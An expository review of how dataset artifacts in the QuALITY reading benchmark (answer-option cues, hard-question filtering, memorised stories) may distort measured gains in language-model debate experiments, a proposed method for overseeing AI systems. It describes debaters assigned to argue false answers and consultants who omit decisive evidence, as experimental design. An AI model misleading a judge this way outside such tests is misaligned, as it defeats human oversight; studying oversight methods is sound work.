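# Reading-comprehension dataset artifacts in language model debate studies

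## How story-based debate experiments work

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable or less informed judge picks one. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find the right answer alone can recognise it after each side has attacked the other's case.

Most experiments on debate between language models have taken their questions from one dataset, QuALITY, which has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly old science-fiction stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. Any measured benefit could come from the debate, but some of it could also come from peculiarities of the stories, questions or test setup. Such peculiarities are called dataset artifacts when they change scores without reflecting the ability under study, and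 several could plausibly affect these experiments.

### The proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the limits of human feedback. People can train a system on some tasks by demonstrating them. There are other tasks they cannot perform but can judge, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to spot. A second system could point out the flaws, but the person may be unable to tell whether the criticism is sound, and would then want a criticism of the criticism. Continuing this series of criticisms leads to debate.

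Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides who won. Each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues used the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. This continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of argument, chosen by two opponents motivated to find each other's weak points, instead of surveying every consideration about Alaska and Bali. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), an announcement for general readers, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

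Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, honesty is the best strategy, and systems trained by playing against themselves should drift towards it. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, in which a fast program H replaces the human judge. If H can only check a proposed answer x to a question q, the method covers problems of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which is the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which includes harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can decide every problem in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe to be much larger than NP. This theorem assumes perfect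 players and a judge that never misreads anything, and Irving and colleagues said that whether it carries over to people and language models is an empirical question.

### Why the judge has to know less

The obvious test would have human judges evaluate debates between systems that outthink them, but hardly any such systems existed in 2018. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can reveal. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". In their first experiment, the hidden information was a picture of a handwritten digit. Two debaters took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The debaters could choose pixels misleadingly but could not fake them. This restriction matters because a debate about hidden information cannot settle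 anything if the judge has no assurance that what is revealed is real.

The story experiments keep this design but replace the picture with a story and the pixels with quotations. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, chose fiction because a judge cannot use general knowledge to work out what happens in an invented world. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave another reason for hiding the text: a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge. They also had a practical reason for using stories. Language models trained to be honest often concede when told to defend a false answer to, say, a mathematics problem, but a long story usually contains some passage that makes a wrong answer look plausible.

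Hiding the text from the judge has critics, some of whom run debate experiments themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, described the judge in these tests as "artificially" limited. Future systems will presumably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, not just in having read a document. One alternative is to show the judge everything but use a weaker model as the judge. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, argued that hiding the text leaves the judge's reasoning intact but captures only one part of the gap that matters, while a weak model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Researchers have not settled on one approach. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) the judge sees the whole problem,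 while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) combines several kinds of gap because each has its own limitations.

### One trial

A debate transcript that Khan and colleagues published illustrates the procedure. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answer options, she is the friend and neighbour of a character called Eddie. In option A, she joins Eddie on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but enjoy lunch together. In option B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. Two language models that have read the story must each defend one option. They argue for three rounds, writing simultaneously in each round so that neither sees the other's latest argument, and each argument is limited to 150 words. Software checks their quotations against the story.

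In the opening round, debater A quotes Eddie on looking for uranium, then the suggestion that they eat their sandwiches and go home. Debater B quotes a passage in which Eddie explains isotopes at length, which on its own looks like good evidence for B. In the next round, debater A points out that the explanation comes later, at dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Debater B offers another of Eddie's explanations, about chain reactions, and by the final round claims only that Teena goes on learning throughout the story. The human judge, who has read only this transcript, concludes that the lesson took place at dinner and chooses A, the correct answer, with 85% confidence.

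Michael and colleagues varied the design by letting the judge question the debaters between rounds and decide when to stop, with a small deduction for every extra round. Both designs assign the debaters their answers, whereas Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal wanted trained debaters to be free to choose their answers, and even to agree. For tests, however, Irving and colleagues also assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, since an honest debater that beats every liar would show that honesty wins. Researchers measure the judge's accuracy by repeating such trials over many questions, and blind guessing between two options scores 50%.

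### Baselines, consultancy and the size of the benefit

An accuracy figure means little until one knows what the judge would have scored otherwise. The no-story baseline is the judge's accuracy from the question and the two options alone, with no story and no debate. Khan and colleagues call this the "naive" judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it "QA without article". The full-story baseline is the judge's accuracy with the whole text in front of it ("expert", or "QA with article"). Two measures follow:

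Debate gain = accuracy after debate − no-story baseline

Gap recovered = debate gain ÷ (full-story baseline − no-story baseline)

If a hypothetical judge scores 50% without the story, 75% after debate and 90% with the story, the debate gain is 25 percentage points, and the gap recovered is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%.

Neither measure separates the effect of having an opponent from the effect of having any well-informed help. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to separate them. A single consultant reads the story and argues for one option while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the wrong option half the time. They give the consultant twice the space of a single debater, so that the judge has the same amount of argument to read per round as in a debate.

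Another of Khan and colleagues' transcripts shows the problem with consultancy. The question is why nobody in a small town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is an interstellar visitor, and the story has a line about travelling for centuries between habitable star systems. The consultant, assigned to argue that Gorka is using a false name, quotes one baffled local after another and omits that line. The judge asks sensible questions, including whether Gorka might be a recluse, but never sees the decisive line, which an opposing debater could have quoted.

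Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their outputs. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, that training rewards whatever sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes the same structure in ordinary use, whenever a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. Real advisers may be right much more than half the time, but the consultant in these experiments argues for the correct answer only half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores exactly 50%, as does one who never does, so a trusting judge can do worse with a consultant than with no help. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline.

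"Debate helps" can mean that judges do better with debate than with no help, better than with a consultant, or about as well as if they had read the story. A judge may beat the no-story baseline because of a few well-chosen quotations, whoever supplies them. Beating consultancy is evidence that the opposing debater contributes something, though the comparison is only with an adviser whom the experimenters made unreliable. Matching the full-story baseline is the most demanding result, and Kenton and colleagues counted it, along with a large lead over the no-story baseline, as strong evidence for debate. But a judge model that reads long texts badly will have a low full-story baseline, so debate will seem to close more of the gap between the two baselines.

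### Four suspected artifacts

- Remembered stories. Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had met these stories in training, because they are freely available from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. This does no harm in a debater, which gets the text anyway, but a judge model that recalls the plot is not the ignorant judge that the design requires.
- Questions answerable without the text. Common sense, or familiarity with how such stories usually go, may be enough to settle some questions. On those the judge has little need of a debate, and a correct verdict says little about whether debate works.
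- Cues in the options. The correct option may be longer, more specific or more carefully worded than the wrong one, and a judge could favour it for that alone. Experimenters also cut QuALITY's four options to two, and their choice of which wrong option to keep affects what cues remain.
- The hidden-story setup. The judge lacks one thing, the text, and the debaters can supply it in pieces that software has certified as genuine. Some of the measured benefit may come from this delivery of evidence and little from the arguing, and Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotes a debater could simply invent a rival story.

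It is tempting to assume that every artifact flatters debate. An artifact may raise or lower a measured gain, however, and its direction has to be worked out case by case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a judge model remembers the answers to a fifth of the questions and that nobody can talk it out of them. On the remaining questions it performs as it would have without any memory. The outcome depends on when the memory comes into play:

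| | No-story baseline | Consultancy | Debate | Full-story baseline | Debate gain | Lead over consultancy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of the stories | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 25 points | 15 points | 62.5% |
| The question alone is enough to prompt the memory | 60% | 68% | 80% | 92% | 20 points | 12 points | 62.5% |
| Only quotations from the story prompt the memory | 50% | 68% | 80% | 92% | 30 points | 12 points | 71.4% |

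If the question alone is enough for the model to remember the story, every score rises, the low ones most, and the debate gain shrinks. The gap recovered stays the same because its numerator and denominator shrink in proportion. If the model remembers the story only after seeing a passage from it, the no-story baseline stays at 50% and doesn't reveal the problem, while the debate gain grows by five points that come from recall rather than debate. Debate's lead over consultancy falls in both cases, because a consultant's quotations prompt recall as effectively as a debater's do.

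Cues in the answer options can also raise or lower the measured gain from debate. If the correct option looks better even without the story, the no-story baseline rises and debate has less room to improve on it. If the wrong option looks better, the baseline may fall below 50%, and part of the gain from debate then only offsets the misleading options. Hiding the story should mostly inflate debate's gain over this baseline, because judges see quotes from the story in debate but none of its text in the baseline. It distorts the comparison with consultancy less, since the consultant can quote too, but a consultant defending the wrong answer will avoid passages that an opposing debater would quote.

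## What the QuALITY questions give away without the story

How much a judge can work out from a QuALITY question alone depends on how people wrote the options and which questions they kept. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built QuALITY to test whether language models can understand long documents. They wanted questions that people could answer after reading the whole text but not after skimming it, and paid their writers accordingly.

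### Writing and checking the questions

The dataset covers 381 English texts, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of these, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, 66 are articles from the magazine *Slate* and 30 are other non-fiction. Three-quarters of the questions are about the Gutenberg stories. About 40% of these stories were well over the 6,000-word limit, so Pang and colleagues cut them short, leaving some without their endings.

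The QuALITY team hired 22 freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text, and each wrote ten questions with four options. They earned $12.50 per text, plus a bonus of $1.20 for every question that met three conditions: most of the people who later checked it agreed with the writer's answer, most rated it clear and answerable, and most of a separate group of hurried readers got it wrong. On average, about four questions in ten earned the bonus. Between rounds, the writers learned which wrong options the checkers had found most tempting. They therefore had both the motive and the information to write wrong answers that attract people who have not read the text properly.

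Five annotators attempted each question. They could read the question and its options for as long as they liked before seeing the text, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Their instructions told them to guess if unsure, and a blank counted as wrong. If most of the five failed, the question went into QuALITY-HARD, which holds 3,360 questions, about half of the dataset. The annotators' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching, so a question that qualified for QuALITY-HARD in an early round might not have qualified in a later one.

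Other annotators read each text without a time limit and answered all 20 questions about it. Three annotators answered each question, or five if it was meant for the development or test set. They also said whether the question was clear, how much of the text one needed to answer it, and which of the options they had rejected was the best distractor. Pang and colleagues kept the 88% of questions for which a majority agreed on the answer and a majority found the question clear. Three new annotators then answered a sample of the remaining questions, and their majority vote was right on 97% of the easier half and 89% of the HARD half.

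Experimenters can use the best-distractor vote to choose which wrong answer a debater will defend, but the vote is noisy. Annotators' median agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.71 on the answers but only 0.21 on the best distractor. The annotators also voted after reading the story. An option that misuses a real event from the story may tempt someone who half remembers the event but seem arbitrary to a judge who has never seen the text.

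One of the sample questions that Pang and colleagues printed asks for the greatest fear of a character called Russell. The options, in paraphrase, are:

- (a) disappointment
- (b) going mad
- (c) getting lost with nobody else around
- (d) never dying

The answer is (c). Someone who knows only that the question comes from an old science-fiction story could make an informed guess, but no more. Disappointment is a mild thing to fear most, and being lost and alone suits the genre, but so does madness. The question is in the easier half.

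### Scores with the text removed

Pang and colleagues looked for dataset artifacts with a question-only test, in which a model sees the question and options but not the text. Their best model was DeBERTaV3-large, which they trained first on RACE, a large collection of English exam questions for Chinese school pupils, and then on QuALITY. It chose the right option 43.3% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%. It scored 38.2% on the HARD questions, which implies about 48% on the rest. When search software supplied extracts from the text, the same kind of model scored 55.4%, about 30 points above chance. About 18 of those points were therefore achievable without the text.

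That comparison could mean that the questions give away their answers or that the model reads poorly. Pang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, suggesting that models of the time made little use of the extracts. Later results support them. On NYU MLL's *QuALITY* leaderboard, a system built on GPT-4 reached 82.6% in June 2023 with access to the text. But poor reading can't explain the 43.3%, which a fairly small model from 2021 scored without seeing the story.

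After training on RACE alone, the model scored 36.5% on QuALITY questions without the text. It had never seen a QuALITY question, so it must have relied on general expectations about which answers tend to be right. Training on QuALITY as well raised the score by about seven points, to 43.3%. Few of the test questions came from writers whose work was in the training set, so the model can hardly have gained those points by learning individual writers' habits. It may have learned habits that the writers shared, or it may have benefited from more training.

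Pang and colleagues also tried a rule that picks the option with the largest share of its words in the text. It scored 26.6%, barely above chance. This matters for debate because a judge who sees quotations might otherwise answer correctly by matching their words to the options. Matching against the whole text barely helps, but debaters choose their quotations and could make one option seem to match better. The rule cannot detect cues in the options themselves.

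Newer models do much better without special training. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave three Google models 3,972 QuALITY questions with the text deleted. At least two of the three answered correctly on 49.7% of the questions, compared with the 15.6% expected from independent guessing. All three were right on 28.8%. At most one model was right on each of the other 50.3%, so the three models' average accuracy must lie between 43% (if none was right on any of those) and 60% (if exactly one was right on each). Even the lower limit is about equal to the accuracy of the specially trained model of 2021.

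The models may have answered some questions correctly because they had read the stories in training, since a character's name can be enough to identify a story. For half of these questions, at least two of the three models did not need the text, whether they relied on memory or guesswork.

Eltahir and colleagues applied the same test to RACE and flagged 64.4% of its questions, so QuALITY is not an especially bad case. Leakage on this scale can be avoided. In *LongBench v2* (2024), experts wrote and reviewed multiple-choice questions about long documents, and most models scored between 25% and 30% without the documents, close to random guessing. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, however, and newer ones might score higher.

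### Cues in the answer options

Researchers can isolate the answer options by removing the question as well as the story, so that the model sees only a list of answers. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four openly available models this way on three benchmarks covering school science, academic subjects and everyday situations. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models clearly beat a policy of always choosing the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 percentage points. They didn't seem to be reciting memorised answers, because when they saw the question with the options left blank, or with the correct answer in all four, they did not pick the right letter much more often than they would have by always choosing the most common one.

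The same researchers tested whether individual options gave away the answer or whether the models had to compare them. They had the models label each option true or false on its own, then converted those labels into a score comparable with ordinary multiple choice. On the science and academic benchmarks, the models did worse this way than when they saw the full list, so some options evidently look right only when compared with the others.

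Length and wording are the cues that exam candidates know best. A correct answer often needs a qualification to be strictly true, while a wrong one can be short and blunt. Style can also give an answer away. People wrote the correct endings in HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, and a model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger suspected that this was why models scored best on it. QuALITY avoids this problem because one person wrote all four options for each question, but that person still knew which option had to be correct when checked.

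A plausible-looking list is harder to write than it sounds. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, give the example of a question about the name of Mina's sister, with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Nobody needs the passage to rule out David. They measured how far a model could narrow down the options without the passage by computing an effective number of options:

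N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives each option. N is 4 when all four options are equally likely, 1 when the model is certain of one, and 3 when it rules out David and gives the other three equal probability. Models trained without passages scored between 52% and 69% on three reading tests with four options per question. Part of the skill carried over from one test to another, so the models were not relying only on the quirks of a single dataset.

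People can exploit the same weaknesses, which matters for debates with human judges. Liusie and colleagues took the 100 questions on which the model was most certain without the passage and the 100 on which it was least certain, and gave them to three graduate students, also without the passages. The students averaged 92% on the first set and 32% on the second. An average no-story baseline can therefore hide a mix of questions that hardly need a debate and questions on which the judge is guessing.

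Similarity between options is a subtler cue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a science item whose options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only these options, a Gemini model correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer to the hidden question, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. Some QuALITY options seem well protected against this. One question asks how many caves two characters had travelled through, and offers thirty-seven, forty-seven, thirty and forty. No number stands out, because each shares its tens digit with one other option and its final digit with another.

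Different cues can also favour different options in the same question. One HARD question asks how Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The correct answer is that she regrets reacting before she had watched it to the end. At 15 words, it is much longer than the other options, which would help a judge who favours long answers. But two of the wrong options have her objecting to the advert's treatment of the military or of a Mexican family. These are familiar complaints about advertising, so a judge going by plausibility could easily choose one of them.

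### Shallow cues or sensible inference

Researchers disagree about whether a multiple-choice test is flawed if a model can do well without seeing the questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) think such success exposes a basic weakness of the format, because telling right options from wrong ones is easier than producing an answer. When they trained a small model on the options alone and tested it on new items, it scored 39% on MMLU, an academic benchmark where chance is 25%, and 41% on a harder ten-option version, where chance is 10%.

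Without that training, the same model scored only 23% on the ten-option version. This gap is a reason to interpret Pang and colleagues' 43.3% cautiously, since their model had also been trained on similar questions. Training teaches a model to use cues in the options, some of which a debate judge working from a prompt may miss.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that much of this success is less shallow than it looks. They gave 12 models the answer options without the questions, and examined 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote before answering science items. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements or worked out what the missing question probably was. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched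 the real one 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Explanations that relied on shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer. The explanations passed three standard checks, but the researchers treat them only as soft evidence because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

A later audit, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), applied this distinction by counting an item as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options but could not reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. The 6% is approximate because another model judged whether each reconstructed question matched the original, and it agreed with human annotators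 82% of the time. But the drop from 83% is too large for the judging model's errors to explain.

Cues can also be present without a model relying on them. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) assembled 820 questions to expose models that depend too heavily on the answer options. The 12 models they tested showed no such dependence when they could also see the question.

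*BenchMarker* covered 12 benchmarks but not QuALITY, so it is unclear how much of the success on QuALITY without the story comes from shallow cues. This matters less for measuring debate than for designing a reading test, where it determines whether an item is faulty. A judge who correctly infers that a stranded spaceman would dread isolation is reasoning legitimately, but still knows more than the experiment assumes. The no-story baseline includes the effects of both this kind of knowledge and any shallow cues.

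The difference may matter more once the debate starts. A debater can answer a judge's theory about the plot by quoting the story, but it is harder to argue against a preference for the longer option, which the judge may not be aware of.

### From four options to two

Debate experiments keep the correct answer and one wrong one. To see what this does to the no-story baseline, suppose that a judge without the story gives the correct option a weight of 0.43 and each wrong option 0.19, and chooses in proportion to the weights. The judge is then right 43% of the time with four options, like the best question-only model of 2021. If the experimenter keeps a wrong option at random, the judge's accuracy becomes

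0.43 ÷ (0.43 + 0.19) = 69%

Now suppose that one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, with a weight of 0.35, and that the remaining two have 0.11 each. The judge still scores 43% with four options. If the experimenter keeps the tempting one, accuracy with two options is

0.43 ÷ (0.43 + 0.35) = 55%

The choice of wrong option alone accounts for 14 points before any debate takes place. These numbers depend on the assumption that removing two options leaves the relative appeal of the other two unchanged, which will not always be true. For example, a car engine stands out as the odd option among three kitchen items, but not when the only other option is a frying pan.

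The result also depends on how the judge reaches 43% with four options. The judge might know the answer to 24% of the questions and guess blindly on the rest. With two options, this judge would score 62%, whichever wrong option remains. Alternatively, the judge might rank the options and always choose the top one. If the experimenter keeps the wrong option that this judge ranks highest on each question, the judge will be right only where it already ranked the correct answer first among all four. Its accuracy would then stay at 43%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

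| How a judge without the story reaches 43% on four options | Two options, wrong one kept at random | Two options, most tempting wrong one kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses in proportion to the weights above | 69% | 55% |
| Knows 24% of the answers and guesses the rest | 62% | 62% |
| Always takes the favourite | 62%* | 43% |

*If the correct answer is equally likely to rank second, third or fourth when it does not come first.

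Real judges probably mix these strategies, and the annotators' best distractor will often differ from the option a particular judge finds most tempting. Khan and colleagues, who filtered their questions more strictly, measured no-story baselines of 48% for model judges and 60% for people, both within the table's range. If judges reached 80% after debate whatever the baseline, the gain from debate would range from 11 to 37 points. But accuracy after debate would also change, because a weak wrong answer is easier to argue against.

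Reducing the options to two does not alone remove cues. TruthfulQA moved to a two-option version after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the original. Chandak and colleagues' small model still scored 83% on the new version without seeing the questions. They remarked that fewer options, if anything, make the task easier.

A judge choosing between two answers can find the right one by ruling out the wrong one. Eltahir and colleagues measured how much models gain from ruling out options in ordinary multiple choice. They pooled the options of five questions about the same text into one list of 20, which gave each question additional wrong options that were harder to dismiss. The models could read the text and had to match each question with its answer. The strongest model lost 3 points on QuALITY and the weakest lost 24, but none lost anything when the researchers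 instead filled the list with answers to unrelated questions. Elimination thus accounted for a good deal of the weaker models' ordinary scores, and debate experiments often use a weaker model as the judge.

### How selecting hard questions may lower the baseline

Questions whose wording gives away the answer raise the no-story baseline, but selecting hard questions may lower it. The hurried annotators read the question and options before they saw the text, and those who could not find the answer in 40 seconds had a financial reason to guess. Many of them would have guessed right if the wording suggested the correct answer, which would have put the question in the easier half. They would have tended to miss questions whose wording suggested a wrong answer, and those questions would have counted as HARD.

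An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. A dataset has equal numbers of questions with helpful, neutral and misleading wording. Each hurried reader has a 70% chance of answering a helpful question correctly, a 40% chance for a neutral one and a 20% chance for a misleading one. A question becomes HARD if at least three of its five readers miss it, which happens to 16% of the helpful questions, 68% of the neutral ones and 94% of the misleading ones. The share of misleading questions therefore rises from a third of the dataset to 53% of the HARD set, while the share of helpful ones falls to 9%.

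Pang and colleagues' scores fit the first part of this account. Without the text, the model trained only on RACE, which had only general expectations to go on, scored about 43% on the easier half and 30% on the HARD half. Difficulty alone need not produce such a gap. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023), a model without the passages scored between 49% and 51% at all four exam levels, although its accuracy with the passages fell from 90% at the lowest level to 64% at the highest. Those exams apparently get harder because the reading does, whereas QuALITY-HARD seems to be harder partly because readers can guess fewer of its answers.

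Every HARD-set score quoted here is above the 25% expected from guessing, including 38.2% for the best question-only model, so the scores do not show that HARD wording is misleading on average. Misleading questions may be common enough to lower the average without outnumbering the helpful ones.

The effect should be strongest for judges who resemble whoever did the filtering. Eltahir and colleagues filtered in an extreme way, removing every question that at least two of their three models could answer without the text. As they note, the three models' no-text scores on the remaining questions were "low by construction". Qwen3-8B, which played no part in the selection, still scored 33%, so it was using cues that the filter had missed. People chose the HARD questions, so human judges should lose more of their no-story accuracy than model judges. Khan and colleagues' baselines are higher for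 people than for models, which doesn't obviously fit this prediction, but people may be better guessers to begin with.

The idea that this selection enlarges the debate gain is still a hypothesis. The scores above come from models choosing among four options, while debate judges choose between two. A lower baseline also produces a larger gain only if accuracy after debate falls by less than the baseline does. Accuracy after debate might well fall, because the untimed annotators said that 81% of HARD questions required at least a long paragraph or two of the text, against 74% of the others, and spread-out evidence is harder to convey in a few short quotations. The annotators were also slightly less likely to find HARD questions clear. Where careful readers disagree about the answer, debate may not settle it, and the full-story baseline will be lower too.

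Even if the gain does grow, not everyone would call the extra part spurious. One purpose of debate is to correct a judge's mistaken first impression, and questions that create such impressions are a reasonable place to test it. But the results may not generalise to other questions. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warned that building a test from the items a model fails can leave out whole skills that the task requires, because the model already has them. Selecting questions that hurried people fail carries a similar risk. First impressions are unusually unreliable on QuALITY-HARD, so the gain from debate there could be larger than on an ordinary mixture of questions.

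## Whether language models have already read the stories

A model that answers a QuALITY question without being given the story may be relying on the wording, or it may have learned the story during training. Researchers call the second case contamination, a term that also covers training data containing the test's questions or answers.

### How stories and answers reach the training data

Most of QuALITY's texts come from Project Gutenberg, and model developers have long used old books as training data. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3's training data contained almost all of the Children's Book Test, a reading benchmark made from old children's books. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a benchmark based mostly on recent novels, warned that long-text reading tests often use existing datasets or, for copyright reasons, old books,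 and that models have probably trained on both.

QuALITY's questions are online too. Its training and development sets contain 4,609 questions about 265 texts, with the correct answers marked. The QuALITY team withholds the answers to the 2,128 test questions. Debate experimenters need to know the correct answers, so most will have to use the questions with public answers. Copies also exist outside the original files, because *L-Eval* (2023), another long-text benchmark, reused 202 QuALITY questions about 20 stories and printed one of them with its answer.

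A model's training data can therefore include the story, the labelled question, or both. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a training set scraped from the web, similarly distinguishes input contamination, where the training data contains only the test's inputs, from input-and-label contamination, where it also contains the answers. A model that has memorised only the story still has to find the relevant event and work out the answer. One that has memorised the labelled question can answer it without any information about the plot, but has no advantage on a new question about the same story.

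### Closed-book scores

In a closed-book test, a model answers questions about a text that the prompt names but does not show. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model new material, so they needed texts that models did not already know. They checked QuALITY by running a closed-book test on its 4,609 public questions. Many of these make no sense in isolation, such as those asking what "the author" thinks, so each prompt gave the title and author. GPT-3.5 answered 44.81% correctly and GPT-4 51.30%. When shown the text, they scored 72.60% and 86.09%.

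In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested six newer open models on 1,000 of the same questions, also naming each story's title and author.

| Model | Tested by | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Yang and colleagues | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | Yang and colleagues | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yang and colleagues | 39.5% | 60.4% (extracts only) |
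| Qwen3, four sizes | Atmakuru and Goyal | 44.1–49.8% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B | Atmakuru and Goyal | 44.9% | – |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Atmakuru and Goyal | 29.4% | – |

Yang and colleagues concluded from the gap of roughly 30 points that QuALITY was obscure enough for their purpose, since they needed room for improvement and the gap shows there was plenty. The models could still have remembered parts of the stories, and even partial memory matters for a debate judge.

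Most of these scores are hard to interpret because they are close to the 43.3% that Pang and colleagues' question-only model reached from wording alone. GPT-4's closed-book score of 51.3% could reflect anything from no memorized answers to about a third of them. If GPT-4 guesses at random among the four options whenever it hasn't memorized the answer, it must have memorized 35% of the answers to reach that score, since 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.51. If it guesses as well as the question-only model, 14% is enough. If it guesses slightly better than that, which is plausible for a much larger model, it need not have memorized any.

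Asking for a summary avoids part of this problem, because there are no answer options to provide clues. Yang and colleagues gave several models only a title and author and asked them to summarize the texts. GPT-4 then split each summary into separate claims, checked them against the text and judged which of the true claims were central to it. The researchers divided these counts by the same counts for human-written summaries. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on the texts themselves and one on a large set of rewritten material about them. When asked for more detail, the first version mostly added false claims. The second added more true and central claims, while still making about as many false ones as the two GPT models. This method measures knowledge of the texts more directly than multiple choice does. However, the results are averages, so they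 do not show how many of the stories GPT-4 knew, and a model can sometimes infer a good deal about an article from its title alone.

### Reading a story is not the same as remembering the answers

Atmakuru and Goyal also tested whether the models remembered the stories' wording. They gave each model a 150-token passage from a story, had it write the next 100 tokens, and measured how many two-word sequences its version shared with the original. Before further training, all six models scored about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match. The models could reproduce almost none of the text, yet five of the six still answered between 44% and 50% of the questions correctly. Either they loosely remembered the plots, or they got most of these answers from the wording of the questions and general knowledge.

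The researchers then trained the models on the stories for the equivalent of several complete readings. The overlap scores rose to between 0.36 and 0.66, so the models could now continue many passages fairly closely. No model's accuracy on the questions changed by more than two points. Yang and colleagues had found much the same with Llama 3 8B, which did slightly worse after training on the original texts.

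Training on text that discussed the stories in many different ways did help. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and then write about how pairs and triples of them were related. Training on 455 million tokens of this material raised Llama's closed-book score from 39.49% to 56.22%. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar rise, from 39.27% to 57.03%, with simpler prompts for text such as case studies, discussions and teacher-style explanations.

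Yang (2026) found in a later dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, that practically none of the 16-token sequences in the new material came from the source texts. A developer who searched the training data for copied passages would therefore miss this kind of contamination.

These results suggest that how much a story has been discussed matters more than whether its text was in the training data. That is moderately reassuring for QuALITY, since most of its texts are old magazine stories that few people have written about. Famous novels would be a worse choice. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark partly built from Project Gutenberg novels, requires each book to have an informative encyclopedia entry, and its creators acknowledge that models may answer from memory.

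This reassurance is limited because the models in these training experiments were small by current standards and had no QuALITY answers in the training material described so far. When Atmakuru and Goyal then trained their models on 3,609 labelled questions, accuracy on the 1,000 held-out questions rose by about nine points on average during the reinforcement-learning stage, to between 46% and 59%. They took the steady rise as a sign that the models had probably not trained on QuALITY's questions before. The held-out questions were about the same collection of stories, so training may have taught the models to use what they had already read, or the correct answers to some questions may have revealed facts relevant to others. The models may also just have become better at spotting correct-looking options, as Pang and colleagues' model may have done.

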